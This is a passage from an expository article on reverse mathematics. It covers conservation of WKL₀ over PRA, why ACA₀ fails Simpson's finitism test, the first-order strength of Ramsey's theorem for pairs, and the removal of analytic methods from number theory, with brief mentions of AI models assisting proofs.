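Logicians have also made the model-theoretic proofs finitary. Pakhomov reports that Petr Hájek did so by formalizing the construction of low paths in IΣ₁, and that Jeremy Avigad formalized Harrington's forcing in RCA₀. In 1999 the philosopher John Burgess asked whether the model-theoretic proofs in Simpson's textbook could be given finitist versions. Friedman (1999), in *Finitist proofs of conservation*, answered by replacing the nonstandard model with a theory. He added to PRA a symbol I and an axiom that I is a cut below a certain number c, and showed by cut elimination that the addition produces no new contradictions. He then used nested intervals within the enlarged theory, much as above, to define a cut that satisfies the axioms of WKL₀. The argument needs only EFA and the axiom that the tower function always has a value, so it is well within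 PRA. Friedman added that the conservation theorem implies this axiom about the tower function over a still weaker arithmetic, so his assumptions are the weakest possible.

Bruno Dinis and Fernando Ferreira give a more direct way to eliminate weak König's lemma in *Interpreting weak König's lemma in theories of nonstandard arithmetic*. They start with a weak arithmetic that can express that a number or function is standard. They interpret the numbers of WKL₀ as the standard numbers, and its sets as functions with values 0 and 1, which need not be standard. If a tree is infinite, then for every standard length there is a function that stays in the tree up to that length. The idealization axiom then gives a single function that stays in the tree at all standard lengths, and this function is the path. The standard numbers thus take the place of the semiregular cut. A further interpretation removes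 the nonstandard axioms and yields Friedman's theorem.

### Extending WKL₀

In 1988 Simpson announced that he and his student Douglas Brown had found a system stronger than WKL₀, called WKL₀⁺, that also reduces to PRA. It adds to WKL₀ a form of the Baire category theorem, which concerns dense collections of binary words. A collection is dense if every binary word extends to a word in the collection. For example, the words with at least five 1s form a dense collection.

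Given a sequence of dense collections D₁, D₂, D₃, …, we can build an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s that has an initial segment in each of them by starting with a word in D₁, extending it to a word in D₂, and so on. RCA₀ can carry out this construction if the sequence of collections exists as a set. The new axiom scheme of WKL₀⁺ asserts that such an infinite sequence exists even if the collections are only definable by an arithmetical formula and no set in the system codes them. For instance, let Dₙ contain every word that differs somewhere from the output of program n, or all words if program n does not compute an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s. These collections are dense, and no infinite sequence with an initial segment in each of them is computable.

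Brown and Simpson used forcing to prove that WKL₀⁺ is conservative over RCA₀ for Π¹₁ sentences. We can preserve Σ⁰₁ induction much as in Harrington's proof, with finite words in place of trees. To settle b tests together, we choose an extension of the current word that passes as many of them as possible, so no further extension can pass any of the others. By Parsons's theorem, WKL₀⁺ is then conservative over PRA for Π⁰₂ sentences, and Simpson adds that PRA itself proves this conservation result.

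The gain for ordinary mathematics is in functional analysis, which studies infinite-dimensional spaces. A Banach space is a vector space with a notion of length in which every sequence whose terms get arbitrarily close together has a limit. It is separable if some countable set of its points comes arbitrarily close to every point. WKL₀⁺ proves two basic theorems about separable Banach spaces:

- The open mapping theorem states that if a continuous linear map takes one Banach space onto the whole of another, it takes open sets to open sets.
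- The closed graph theorem states that a linear map between Banach spaces is continuous if its graph is closed.

The textbook proof of the open mapping theorem uses the Baire category theorem. Every point of the second space is the image of some point of the first, so the images of balls of radius 1, 2, 3, … together cover the second space. By the Baire category theorem, the closure of at least one of these images contains a ball. But the closures are given by definitions, and a weak system may be unable to prove that sets coding them exist, so it matters which version of the category theorem is available. Brown and Simpson's *The Baire Category Theorem in Weak Subsystems of Second-Order Arithmetic* (1993), published five years after Simpson's announcement, distinguishes a version that RCA₀ proves from another that needs more. Simpson wrote in 1988 that WKL₀ apparently does not prove the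 two theorems about Banach spaces, which is weaker than a proof that it cannot.

One can also extend WKL₀ to avoid some of the coding that critics of reverse mathematics object to. In *Foundational and Mathematical Uses of Higher Types*, Kohlenbach (1999) considered systems with variables for functions on sets and sequences, and strengthened weak König's lemma to cover trees with more complicated definitions. The resulting principles remain reducible to PRA, and they prove the usual consequences of weak König's lemma for continuous functions themselves, without codes that supply a modulus of continuity. Sanders's examples show that coding can change how strong a theorem is, but Kohlenbach's result makes it unlikely that the reduction of basic analysis depends on coding.

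No system of this kind can be the final one. Weak König's lemma is a Π¹₂ sentence, meaning it has the form "for every set X there is a set Y such that …", with no further quantifiers over sets. Kołodziejczyk reports that Henry Towsner proved in 2015 that all the Π¹₂ sentences that are conservative over RCA₀ for Π¹₁ sentences together form a consistent theory, but that no algorithm can list its members.

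In 2026, Pakhomov proved a conservation result for an extension of WKL₀ using methods no finitist would accept. The extension adds a reflection scheme, Rfn, which is about sets, unlike reflection principles about proofs. For any formula and any given set, Rfn provides a countable family of sets that includes the given one. For members of the family, the formula is true exactly when it is true with its set quantifiers restricted to the family. The scheme yields every comprehension axiom of Z₂ when added to ACA₀, but proves no new Π¹₁ sentences when added to WKL₀. Pakhomov, who found the proof with extensive help from Anthropic's language model Fable 5, writes that he had not expected the conservation result.

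His proof adds sets to a model in uncountably many stages. The weakest assumptions from which he could derive the conservation theorem are PRA and the statement that every Π⁰₂ sentence provable in Z₂ is true. A finitist has no grounds for accepting that statement, and Pakhomov leaves open whether a finitary proof exists. Under Simpson's definition, the theorems of the extended system already count as finitistically reducible, because the definition requires only that the system be conservative. The definition would fit Hilbert's purpose better if it also required a finitary proof of conservation.

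### Why ACA₀ fails the test

ACA₀ proves induction for every formula that quantifies only over numbers, because arithmetical comprehension guarantees that each such formula defines a set. It therefore proves all the axioms of first-order Peano arithmetic (PA). Conversely, any model of PA becomes a model of ACA₀ if we add all the sets that arithmetical formulas define in it. The numbers do not change, so ACA₀ proves no sentence about numbers that PA does not, and its first-order part is exactly PA.

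PA is too strong for Simpson's purpose because it proves the consistency of PRA, which PRA does not. The consistency proof first shows that every numerical term of PRA has a value. This takes induction with a Π⁰₂ hypothesis, as does showing that the Ackermann function always has a value. A second induction, along any proof in PRA, shows that each line is true for all values of its variables, so no proof ends in 0 = 1.

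Neither of the model constructions above can work for ACA₀. Harrington's method keeps the numbers of the original model, and if those numbers violate induction for some arithmetical formula, no choice of sets will give a model of ACA₀. In the model that we cut off below π(b, b), the Ackermann function has no value at (b, b). ACA₀ proves that the function always has a value, so no model of ACA₀ can have exactly these numbers.

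Theorems that imply arithmetical comprehension over RCA₀, such as the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem, fail the test for the same reason. A proof that uses one of them may still have a finitary counterpart, but one first has to find a way to avoid the theorem, as Simpson did with the Ascoli lemma.

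## Ramsey's theorem for pairs, a hard case

Peano's theorem passes Simpson's test because WKL₀ proves it, and the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem fails because it implies the axioms of ACA₀. Neither argument applies to Ramsey's theorem for pairs, because WKL₀ does not prove it and it does not imply the axioms of ACA₀. Logicians did not show that it passes until 2016.

The finite version of the theorem is a puzzle about a party. Among any six guests, three all know one another or three are all strangers to one another. Choose one guest, Ann. Of the other five, she either knows at least three or is a stranger to at least three. Suppose she knows three. If two of them know each other, they form a group of three acquaintances with Ann. Otherwise, the three are strangers to one another. The other case is the same with acquaintances and strangers exchanged. Five guests are not enough, because they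 might sit at a round table and each know only their two neighbours.

In the infinite version, there is a guest for every natural number. If every pair of natural numbers is coloured red or blue, then there is an infinite set of numbers whose pairs all have the same colour. Logicians call such a set homogeneous. For example, if a pair of positive numbers is coloured red when one divides the other and blue otherwise, then the powers of 2 form a red homogeneous set, and the primes form a blue one.

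In the usual proof, we start with 0 and consider its pairs with all the other numbers. At least one colour occurs infinitely often, so we keep only the numbers that give this colour, move on to the least of them, and repeat. The chosen numbers form an infinite sequence in which each member has a single colour with all later members. This colour is the same for infinitely many members, which form a homogeneous set. No algorithm can decide in general whether a colour occurs infinitely often, but with some care we can carry out the proof in ACA₀.

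### Triples and the halting problem

Ramsey's theorem also holds for triples of numbers, and this version implies the axioms of ACA₀. To show this, we colour a triple x < y < z blue if some program numbered below x halts on its own number after more than y but at most z steps, and red otherwise. In the earlier example, only programs 2 and 5 of the first ten ever halted, after 3 and 10 steps. The triple 6, 7, 20 is blue because program 5 halts between steps 7 and 20, while the triple 6, 12, 20 is red.

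One can compute the colour of any triple. Let H be an infinite homogeneous set and x a member of H. All programs below x that ever halt have done so by some step, so x forms a red triple with any two members of H beyond that step. H is therefore red, and we can use it to decide whether program n halts:

1. Find members x < y of H with x greater than n.
2. Run program n for y steps. If it halts, n belongs to K, the halting problem.
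3. If it does not halt by then, it never will. Otherwise H would have a member z beyond the step at which it halts, and the triple x, y, z would be blue.

K is thus computable from H, and the argument can be formalized in RCA₀. Carl Jockusch did the underlying computability analysis in 1972, and Simpson later used it to prove that the theorem for triples is equivalent to ACA₀. The same is true for every larger fixed size.

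The argument does not work for pairs. If we colour x < y blue whenever some program numbered below x halts after more than x but at most y steps, a homogeneous set may be blue. When y is the next member after x in a blue set, some program numbered below x halts within y steps, but others may halt later, so we cannot use the set to decide when to stop waiting for a program to halt.

### Why pairs fit none of the five systems

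Jockusch showed that every computable colouring of pairs has an infinite homogeneous set definable by a Π⁰₂ formula, but that some computable colouring has none definable by a Σ⁰₂ formula ("there is a y such that for every z, …"). Every set computable from K has a Σ⁰₂ definition, so that colouring has no infinite homogeneous set computable from K. All low sets are computable from K, so the model of WKL₀ made of low sets contains the colouring but no infinite homogeneous set for it. WKL₀ therefore does not prove the theorem.

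In 1995, David Seetapun and Theodore Slaman settled an open question by showing that the theorem does not imply the axioms of ACA₀. They proved that for any non-computable set X, every computable colouring of pairs has an infinite homogeneous set that does not compute X. Taking X to be K, one can start from the computable sets and add homogeneous sets one at a time without ever making K computable. This gives a model of RCA₀ in which the theorem for pairs is true and arithmetical comprehension is false.

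In 2012 Jiayi Liu showed that the theorem does not imply weak König's lemma either. It therefore lies strictly between RCA₀ and ACA₀, and neither it nor weak König's lemma implies the other.

The models that establish these facts contain only the ordinary natural numbers, so they do not show which sentences about numbers follow from the theorem. The theorem might have needed strong axioms about numbers even though it needs only weak ones about sets.

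### The pigeonhole principle inside Ramsey's theorem

In 1987, Jeffry Hirst found the first lower bound by showing that, over RCA₀, Ramsey's theorem for pairs implies a collection principle called BΣ⁰₂. Under this principle, if a relation A(x, y) is defined by a Σ⁰₂ formula and every x below a has a y with A(x, y), then there is a single bound b such that every x below a has such a y below b. RCA₀ proves this only for simpler relations. Patey and Yokoyama describe BΣ⁰₂ informally as the principle that a finite union of finite sets is finite.

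The natural proof of the principle uses more induction than RCA₀ has, although the principle looks too obvious to need an axiom. *Ramsey Theory and Bounding in Arithmetic* (2026) gives this proof, in which if b is a bound for the first n values of x, then the larger of b and the next witness is a bound for the first n + 1. The induction is on the statement that a bound exists, which is a Σ⁰₂ formula about n, and RCA₀ has induction only for Σ⁰₁ formulas.

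BΣ⁰₂ is an induction-like principle that Hirst proved equivalent to the infinite pigeonhole principle, which says that if the natural numbers are coloured with finitely many colours, some infinite set of them has a single colour. Ramsey's theorem for pairs implies the pigeonhole principle by an argument that works for any finite number of colours. Given a colouring of the numbers with k colours, we colour a pair red if its two members have the same colour and blue if they do not. An infinite homogeneous set for this colouring of pairs cannot be blue, because any k + 1 of its members would then need k + 1 different colours. So it is red, and all its members have the same colour.

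To derive BΣ⁰₂ from the pigeonhole principle, suppose that A(x, y) has the form "for every v, θ(x, y, v)", where a calculation settles θ. The general case reduces to this one. At stage s, let the guess for each x below a be the least y such that θ(x, y, v) holds for every v below s. Colour s with an x whose guess is largest. By the pigeonhole principle, some x is the colour of infinitely many stages. If A(x, y) holds for this x, its guess never exceeds y, so all the guesses are at most y at those stages. Guesses never decrease, so they all remain at most y and eventually settle on correct witnesses. We can therefore take the bound b to be y + 1.

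### Between collection and induction

In 2001, Peter Cholak, Jockusch and Slaman proved an upper bound on the strength of Ramsey's theorem for pairs. Their result uses IΣ⁰₂, the scheme of induction for Σ⁰₂ formulas, which is stronger than BΣ⁰₂. They showed that adding both weak König's lemma and Ramsey's theorem for pairs to RCA₀ with IΣ⁰₂ yields no new Π¹₁ theorems.

Cholak, Jockusch and Slaman's proof splits the theorem into two parts. The first finds an infinite set C such that, for each x, the colour of the pair x, y stops changing as y runs through C, so each x has a limiting colour. The second finds infinitely many members of C with the same limiting colour and thins them out until all their pairs have that colour, which makes the resulting set homogeneous. The proof also controls two Turing jumps of this set. The first jump is the halting problem relative to the set, and the second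 is the halting problem relative to the first jump. Keeping both simple enough preserves Σ⁰₂ induction when one adds the set to a model.

The first-order part of the theorem for pairs thus lies between BΣ⁰₂ and IΣ⁰₂. These bounds left open whether the theorem is finitistically reducible. A theorem with the strength of BΣ⁰₂ would be reducible, because adding BΣ⁰₂ to RCA₀ yields no new Π⁰₃ theorems, by a result of Parsons, Jeff Paris and Friedman. (A Π⁰₃ sentence has the form "for every x there is a y such that for every z, …".) A theorem with the strength of IΣ⁰₂ would not be reducible, because induction for Σ⁰₂ formulas is equivalent to induction for Π⁰₂ formulas, and so IΣ⁰₂ proves that the Ackermann function always has a value.

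Chi Tat Chong, Slaman and Yue Yang then showed that the theorem for pairs does not imply IΣ⁰₂ by constructing a model with nonstandard numbers in which the theorem is true and Σ⁰₂ induction fails. They started from a model that satisfies bounded monotone enumeration, a principle about the growth of finite trees that implies that the Ackermann function always has a value. Their result therefore left open whether Ramsey's theorem for pairs proves this fact about the Ackermann function, which would have made it fail Simpson's test even without implying IΣ⁰₂.

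### Large finite sets

Determining which Π⁰₂ sentences the theorem proves requires a finite version that measures sets by more than their number of elements. Jussi Ketonen and Robert Solovay introduced a suitable measure. A finite set is ω-large if its number of elements is greater than its least member. For example, {3, 5, 8, 9} is ω-large because it has four elements and its least member is 3, but {5, 8, 9, 20} is not.

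Higher degrees of largeness repeat this idea. A set X with least member m is ωⁿ⁺¹-large if, after m is removed, X still contains m ωⁿ-large subsets, each lying entirely below the next. For example, the set of numbers from 3 to 38 is ω²-large because, after 3 is removed, the rest can be divided into three ω-large sets: 4 to 8, 9 to 18 and 19 to 38.

An interval starting at 3 must be far longer to be ω³-large, because it needs three ω²-large sets after the 3. The shortest possible first set runs from 4 to 94, and the next runs from 95 to a number with 31 digits. As the exponent increases, the lengths grow much like the rows of the Ackermann function. For each standard n, RCA₀ proves that every infinite set has a finite ωⁿ-large subset. It does not prove this for all n at once, since that would imply that the Ackermann function always has a value, which RCA₀ cannot prove.

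Ketonen and Solovay proved that every red-blue colouring of the pairs from an ω⁶-large set has a homogeneous subset with more elements than its least member. But handling one colouring after another requires a homogeneous subset that is itself large to a high degree. Patey and Yokoyama proved that for every k there is an n such that every colouring of the pairs from an ωⁿ-large set has an ωᵏ-large homogeneous subset, and that RCA₀ proves each of these statements.

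They obtained this by dividing Ramsey's theorem into two simpler theorems. We can regard the numbers as players in a tournament, where for x < y a red pair means that x beats y and a blue pair means that y beats x. The Erdős–Moser theorem gives an infinite set of players with no cycles among them, so the results put them in a linear order. By another principle, every infinite linear order has an infinite ascending or descending sequence, and such a sequence of players is homogeneous.

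For the Erdős–Moser part, Patey and Yokoyama used a grouping principle, which provides a sequence of large finite groups such that the colour of a pair from two different groups depends only on the two groups. One can then combine many groups into a set that is large to a higher degree. Patey and Yokoyama first proved an infinite version of the principle and showed that it adds few consequences about numbers. They then derived the finite version from a generalization of Parsons's theorem. By this generalization, if WKL₀ proves that every infinite set has a finite subset with a property that can be checked by calculation, then for some standard natural number n, every ωⁿ-large set has such a subset.

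### The proof that the theorem is finitistically reducible

Patey and Yokoyama prove that every Π⁰₃ sentence provable in WKL₀ together with Ramsey's theorem for pairs is provable from Σ⁰₁ induction alone. The proof again cuts off a nonstandard model at a semiregular cut, which guarantees a model of WKL₀. It also shrinks a finite set in stages, making it homogeneous for one colouring after another.

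It uses a notion of density. A finite set is 0-dense if it is ω-large. It is (m + 1)-dense if every red and blue colouring of its pairs has an m-dense homogeneous subset, and every division of the set into fewer pieces than its least member has at least one m-dense piece. For each ordinary m, RCA₀ proves that every infinite set has an m-dense finite subset, because a set that is large to a high enough degree is m-dense.

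Now suppose that RCA₀ does not prove the sentence "for every x there is a y such that for every z, θ(x, y, z)".

1. There is a countable nonstandard model M of RCA₀ containing a number a such that every y has a z for which θ(a, y, z) is false.
2. In M, choose an infinite set X with very wide gaps. For every y up to a member of X, such a z must occur before the next member.
3. For each ordinary m, X has an m-dense finite subset above a. By Σ⁰₁ induction, this cannot be true of the ordinary numbers only, so X has an m-dense subset Z₀ for some nonstandard m.
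4. List all the colourings and finite sets coded in M. At each stage, shrink the current set to one that is homogeneous for the next colouring, and then to one that leaves a gap around the next finite set, as in the construction of a semiregular cut. Also remove the least member. This uses up only an ordinary number of degrees of density, so the density is still nonstandard after any ordinary number of stages.
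5. Let I consist of all numbers below the least member of at least one of the sets Z₀, Z₁, Z₂, ….

I is semiregular and gives a model of WKL₀. Every colouring in this model is the restriction to I of a colouring coded in M, for which some set Zᵢ is homogeneous. The least members of Zᵢ and of all later sets belong to Zᵢ and are unbounded in I. The part of Zᵢ inside I is therefore an infinite homogeneous set in the model, so Ramsey's theorem is true there.

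The original sentence is still false. Every y in I lies below the least member of some later set. That least member belongs to X, and the next member of X is also in I, so I contains a z for which θ(a, y, z) is false. Therefore, WKL₀ with Ramsey's theorem for pairs does not prove the sentence.

Since RCA₀ is conservative over PRA for Π⁰₂ sentences, Ramsey's theorem for pairs is finitistically reducible. Quanta Magazine (2016) reported that the question of whether it was reducible had eluded experts for two decades. Andreas Podelski and Andrey Rybalchenko developed a method that uses the theorem to verify that programs halt. The claim that a program halts on every input is a Π⁰₂ sentence. If WKL₀ with Ramsey's theorem for pairs proves it, then so does PRA, and a primitive recursive function bounds the program's running time.

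Kołodziejczyk and Yokoyama (2018), in *Some upper bounds on ordinal-valued Ramsey numbers for colourings of pairs*, showed that every red and blue colouring of the pairs from an ω³⁰⁰ⁿ-large set has an ωⁿ-large homogeneous subset. This explicit bound allows a more direct proof of conservation, since one can start with a set whose exponent is nonstandard and divide the exponent by 300 at each stage, which leaves it nonstandard.

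The factor of 300 was far from the best possible. Le Houérou and Patey (2026), in *Largeness notions and polytime translation for ∀Σ⁰₃-consequences of RT²₂*, report a bound of ω²ⁿ⁺³ for sets whose least member is at least 17. Henryk Kotlarski and colleagues had earlier found a lower bound with exponent 2n − 1 for a slightly different notion of largeness, so the true exponent is close to 2n. Le Houérou and Patey also describe how Kołodziejczyk, Tin Lok Wong and Yokoyama formalized the conservation argument as a translation of proofs. The translation brings the result closer to what a finitist could accept, because the model construction uses infinitely many steps.

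### The exact first-order part

Patey and Yokoyama's theorem left open whether Ramsey's theorem for pairs proves more complicated sentences about numbers that BΣ⁰₂ does not prove. The precise question was whether RCA₀ with Ramsey's theorem for pairs and two colours is Π¹₁-conservative over RCA₀ with BΣ⁰₂.

Le Houérou, Patey and Yokoyama (2023), in *Π⁰₄ conservation of Ramsey's theorem for pairs*, proved conservation for sentences with one more quantifier. Their method must keep a sentence T of the form "for every x there is a y such that for every z, θ(x, y, z)" true when one cuts off the model. Wide gaps are no longer enough for this, so the method requires the pieces of a large set to be far apart in a stronger sense. If one piece follows another, for every x below the greatest member of the earlier piece there must be a y below the least member of the later piece that works for all z below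 the later piece's greatest member. BΣ⁰₂ guarantees that such pieces exist, because it gives a single bound on the witnesses y for all these x. Le Houérou, Patey and Yokoyama later corrected an error in the first published proof, in the part about linear orders.

*An isomorphism theorem for models of weak König's lemma without primitive recursion* (Fiori-Carones, Kołodziejczyk and colleagues, 2024) showed that two countable models of a weak version of WKL₀ are isomorphic if they have the same numbers and share a set for which Σ₁ induction fails. It follows that Ramsey's theorem for pairs is Π¹₁-conservative over BΣ⁰₂ if it is conservative for Π⁰₅ sentences, including those that begin with a quantifier over all sets. Proving conservativity at this next level would therefore have been enough to answer the whole question. A positive answer was not certain, because *How strong is Ramsey's theorem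 if infinity can be weak?* (2020) had shown that a related principle, a "jumped version" of the theorem, proves new Π⁰₅ sentences.

Le Houérou, Patey and Yokoyama (2026), in *Conservation of Ramsey's theorem for pairs and well-foundedness*, obtained full Π¹₁ conservation over BΣ⁰₂ by adding to both sides the statement that a computable ordering of type ε₀, the kind used in Gentzen's consistency proof, has no infinite descending sequence. They also showed that it is enough to assume this for each of an infinite series of shorter orderings, a weaker assumption equivalent to the principle that held in the model of Chong, Slaman and Yang. But Ramsey's theorem for pairs cannot prove this even for the shortest ordering in the series, which has type ω^ω.

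Ikari and Yokoyama (2026), in *Low-like basis theorems for Ramsey's theorem for pairs in first-order arithmetic*, simplified the proof of Cholak, Jockusch and Slaman's conservation theorem. They used IΣ⁰₂ to construct homogeneous sets that are "weakly low". Given a computable colouring, they first fix a set P that computes a path through every infinite binary tree computable from K, then build a homogeneous set whose Turing jump is computable from P. This proof is simpler because it controls only one jump, whereas the original controlled two.

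In June 2026, Le Houérou and colleagues still described the Π¹₁ question as a major open problem. Later that year, Hank Yu-Shiang Hwang proved that the answer is yes, as Patey (2026) reports in *The first-order part of the Ordered Variable Word theorem*. Together with Hirst's lower bound, this means that Ramsey's theorem for pairs and two colours proves exactly the same sentences about numbers as RCA₀ with BΣ⁰₂.

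Hwang's result does not affect finitistic reducibility, nor would a negative answer have done so, because Simpson's definition concerns Π⁰₁ sentences and Patey and Yokoyama had already proved conservation up to Π⁰₃. After the Π⁰₄ theorem, a counterexample to conservation would have needed at least five alternating quantifiers over numbers. BΣ⁰₂ is not provable in RCA₀, but adding it to RCA₀ proves no new Π⁰₂ sentences.

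The strength of the theorem depends on whether the number of colours is fixed. In RCA₀, the theorem for three colours follows from the theorem for two by treating two of the colours as one and, if necessary, applying the theorem again to separate them. The same method works for any fixed number of colours, so each of these versions is finitistically reducible. Proving the theorem for all numbers of colours in a single statement would require an induction that RCA₀ lacks. In *The strength of Ramsey's theorem for pairs and arbitrarily many colors*, Slaman and Yokoyama (2017) showed that the first-order part of this statement is exactly BΣ⁰₃, the collection principle one level up. BΣ⁰₃ implies IΣ⁰₂, and hence that the Ackermann function always has a value. The version for arbitrarily many colours therefore fails Simpson's test.

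The tree theorem for pairs, due to Jennifer Chubb, Hirst and Timothy McNicholl, raises a similar question. One colours the pairs of binary words in which one word is an initial segment of the other, and seeks a set of words that branches like the full binary tree and whose comparable pairs all have the same colour. The theorem implies Ramsey's theorem for pairs and is strictly stronger. In October 2026, Patey determined the first-order part of the corresponding theorem for colourings of single words, using a key lemma found by Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 5.5. He lists the first-order part of the theorem for pairs as open. But Le Houérou and Patey (2026), in *Π⁰₄ conservation of a Carlson–Simpson lemma for 1-variable words*, had already shown that the tree theorem for pairs, even together with WKL₀, proves no Π⁰₄ sentences beyond those provable from BΣ⁰₂, so it is finitistically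 reducible.

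## How much mathematics can be reduced, and how long the finitary proofs become

In 1988 Simpson listed theorems from several branches of mathematics that can be proved in WKL₀ or WKL₀⁺. The table below adds later results to his list and gives theorems that fail his test in the right-hand column. Each of these, together with RCA₀, proves the consistency of PRA, which PRA itself does not prove.

| Field | Finitistically reducible | Not reducible over RCA₀ |
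|---|---|---|
| Analysis | Heine–Borel theorem; every continuous function on a closed bounded rectangle has an integral and a maximum; Peano's theorem on differential equations; Hahn–Banach and open mapping theorems for separable Banach spaces | Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem; Ascoli lemma; every bounded increasing sequence converges |
| Algebra | Every countable commutative ring has a prime ideal; every countable field has a unique algebraic closure; Artin's solution of Hilbert's 17th problem | Every countable commutative ring has a maximal ideal; every countable vector space has a basis |
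| Logic and combinatorics | Completeness of first-order logic; Ramsey's theorem for pairs and two colours | Ramsey's theorem for triples; Ramsey's theorem for pairs and arbitrarily many colours |
| Sets of real numbers | The real numbers are uncountable | Every uncountable closed set has a perfect subset; Cantor–Bendixson theorem |

Some of the reducible theorems seem to need much stronger axioms. The Hahn–Banach theorem, for example, states that a continuous linear function from a subspace of a Banach space to the real numbers can be extended to the whole space without increasing its norm. The textbook proof for arbitrary spaces uses the axiom of choice, but WKL₀ is enough for separable spaces. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, everyday applications rarely require the full generality of theorems that depend on the axiom of choice.

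Hilbert's 17th problem shows what a reduction provides. The polynomial x² − 2x + 2 is never negative, because it equals (x − 1)² + 1². Hilbert asked whether every polynomial that is never negative is a sum of squares of rational functions (quotients of polynomials). In 1927 Emil Artin proved that it is, using a theory of ordered fields that he had developed with Otto Schreier. If f is not such a sum, the theory provides an ordering of the rational functions in which f counts as negative, and it follows that f is negative at some actual numbers.

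There are only countably many rational functions with rational coefficients, so weak König's lemma can supply the ordering. Each digit of a binary word marks one rational function as positive or negative. Discarding the words that violate the rules for an ordering leaves a tree, and any path through it is an ordering. Simpson notes that the whole proof can be carried out in WKL₀.

Artin's theorem for polynomials with rational coefficients is also a Π⁰₂ sentence. For every such polynomial f, there is either a rational point where f is negative or a list of rational functions whose squares add up to f, and a calculation can check either one. By Friedman's conservation theorem, some primitive recursive function finds such a point or list for every f, although the proof in WKL₀ refers to an infinite ordering without computing it.

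### The 85 percent estimate

Simpson estimated that "at least 85% of existing mathematics" can be formalized in WKL₀, WKL₀⁺ or stronger systems that are conservative over PRA for Π⁰₂ sentences. He based the estimate on his experience that many branches of mathematics depend on a few key existence theorems whose proofs are not constructive. Once WKL₀ proves these theorems or a reasonable substitute, he wrote, the rest of the branch follows routinely. He thought most "applicable" or "concrete" branches were of this kind, and he excluded highly set-theoretical topics.

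Simpson's 85 percent is best read as the impression of someone who had formalized a great deal of mathematics himself. He did not count theorems or take a sample, and he did not say whether the figure refers to theorems, papers or fields. The phrase "stronger systems" could also include systems that nobody had yet found.

The estimate also concerns theorems, not their textbook proofs. A first course in analysis uses the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem constantly, and results that depend on it there need other proofs in WKL₀. Simpson conceded that the gap between standard proofs and proofs in WKL₀ was "somewhat more worrisome" than the system's inability to prove some theorems. But he thought it no wider than the gap between Leonhard Euler's calculations with infinitely small quantities and Weierstrass's versions of them, which Hilbert had taken as a model.

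### Removing complex analysis from number theory

Number theorists often prove facts about whole numbers by contour integration, which adds up the values of a function of a complex variable along a curve. For example, if a function f has no singularities inside a closed curve, integrating f′/f along the curve and dividing by 2πi gives the number of zeros inside. The zeros of the Riemann zeta function determine how closely a simple formula approximates the number of primes up to x.

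Mathematicians have long asked whether number theory can avoid methods such as contour integration. An integral along a curve reduces to the integral of a continuous function on a closed interval, and WKL₀ proves that every such function has an integral. Simpson concluded that one can formalize contour integration in WKL₀ and then eliminate it by the conservation theorem. Any Π⁰₂ theorem of number theory provable by contour integration is therefore also provable in PRA.

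One application is Dirichlet's theorem, which states that if a and d have no common factor, the sequence a, a + d, a + 2d, … contains infinitely many primes. This is a Π⁰₂ sentence because it means that for all such a and d and every x, the sequence contains a prime greater than x. The prime number theorem states that the number of primes up to x, divided by x/ln x, tends to 1. This means that for every margin of error there is an N such that the ratio is within the margin for every x beyond N, which has one quantifier too many to be Π⁰₂. Specifying N by a formula removes the extra quantifier.

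Simpson (1998), in *elimination of analytic methods in number theory*, noted that this improves on an earlier result of Feferman and Gaisi Takeuti, which eliminated analytic methods only in favour of PA. A week later, Gerard (1998), in a reply under the same title, quoted Simpson as "pretty confident" that the analytic proofs of Dirichlet's theorem and the prime number theorem can be carried out in WKL₀. Simpson had not examined newer work such as Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem, and had found no number theorist interested enough to help. Gerard added that Patrick Cegielski had already placed Dirichlet's theorem within PRA in a 1992 report.

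Logicians have since found proofs of Dirichlet's theorem in still weaker theories. James Hanson recounted the history in *Reverse mathematics and Dirichlet's theorem(Arithmetic prog)*, a discussion that Juho Pitkänen started in 2025. In 1978, Takeuti developed enough complex analysis within PA to carry out the usual proof. Sudac proved the theorem from Σ⁰₁ induction in 2001, and Cornaros and Dimitracopoulos then proved it in EFA, which has exponentiation but not the tower function.

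### Friedman's conjecture

Friedman suspected that Dirichlet's theorem is typical. In *grand conjectures*, Friedman (1999) proposed that EFA proves every theorem published in the *Annals of Mathematics* whose statement involves only finite objects. In *Rota and elementary proofs*, he named Fermat's last theorem and Mordell's conjecture as test cases. Mordell's conjecture, which Gerd Faltings proved in 1983, states that curves of a certain kind have only finitely many points with rational coordinates.

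The conjecture has to be restricted to published theorems, because logicians can easily write down true statements about finite objects that EFA does not prove, such as the consistency of EFA. A Π⁰₂ theorem in the *Annals* would refute the conjecture if the least suitable y grew faster than every fixed stack of exponentials. Fermat's last theorem cannot be a counterexample of this kind, because it is a Π⁰₁ sentence and does not assert that any number exists.

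The evidence in favour consists mostly of individual theorems. Jeremy Avigad's survey *Number theory and elementary arithmetic* (2003) calls EFA "remarkably robust" and collects results showing that it proves many theorems of number theory and combinatorics. However, in a 2002 message with the same title, Avigad wrote that logicians were "a long way" from knowing whether EFA could handle the methods behind Fermat's last theorem.

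Some cases of Fermat's Last Theorem have elementary proofs. Fermat proved it for exponent 4 by infinite descent, which turns any solution in positive whole numbers into a smaller one. Positive whole numbers cannot keep getting smaller, so there is no solution. This argument is an ordinary induction. Wiles's general proof uses a large body of geometry, which McLarty describes as the only known strategy for proving the theorem. Alexander Grothendieck wrote some of the underlying theory using sets so large that the standard axioms of set theory do not prove they exist.

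Colin McLarty showed that these large sets are unnecessary by basing Grothendieck's theory on finite-order arithmetic, which has variables for numbers, sets of numbers, sets of such sets, and so on through finitely many levels. *Andrew Wiles' Proof of Fermat's Last Theorem* (2023) discusses this work and agrees that Wiles's proof needs no axiom about very large sets. Finite-order arithmetic is still much stronger than Z₂, which has only the first two levels.

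Going from there to PA is harder. According to *query about proving Fermat's last theorem in first-order PA* (2019), McLarty considers it clear in principle that the proof works at some finite level, but considers adapting it to PA far from trivial. Angus Macintyre proposed a program for doing this, which by 2019 had reached the general theories the proof uses but was "nowhere near" the details of Wiles's own argument.

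Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that in August 2026 a team of AI agents running an Anthropic model formalized the proof in the proof checker Lean, closely following Wiles. Anthropic says this took about eleven days. The formalization confirms that the theorem is true, but it does not help much with Friedman's conjecture, because Lean's logic is slightly stronger than standard set theory. In the discussion of Dirichlet's theorem, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard wished for a program that could examine a Lean proof and determine which fragment of arithmetic suffices, which he called "far from reality" in 2025. If such a program existed, it could be applied to this formalization.

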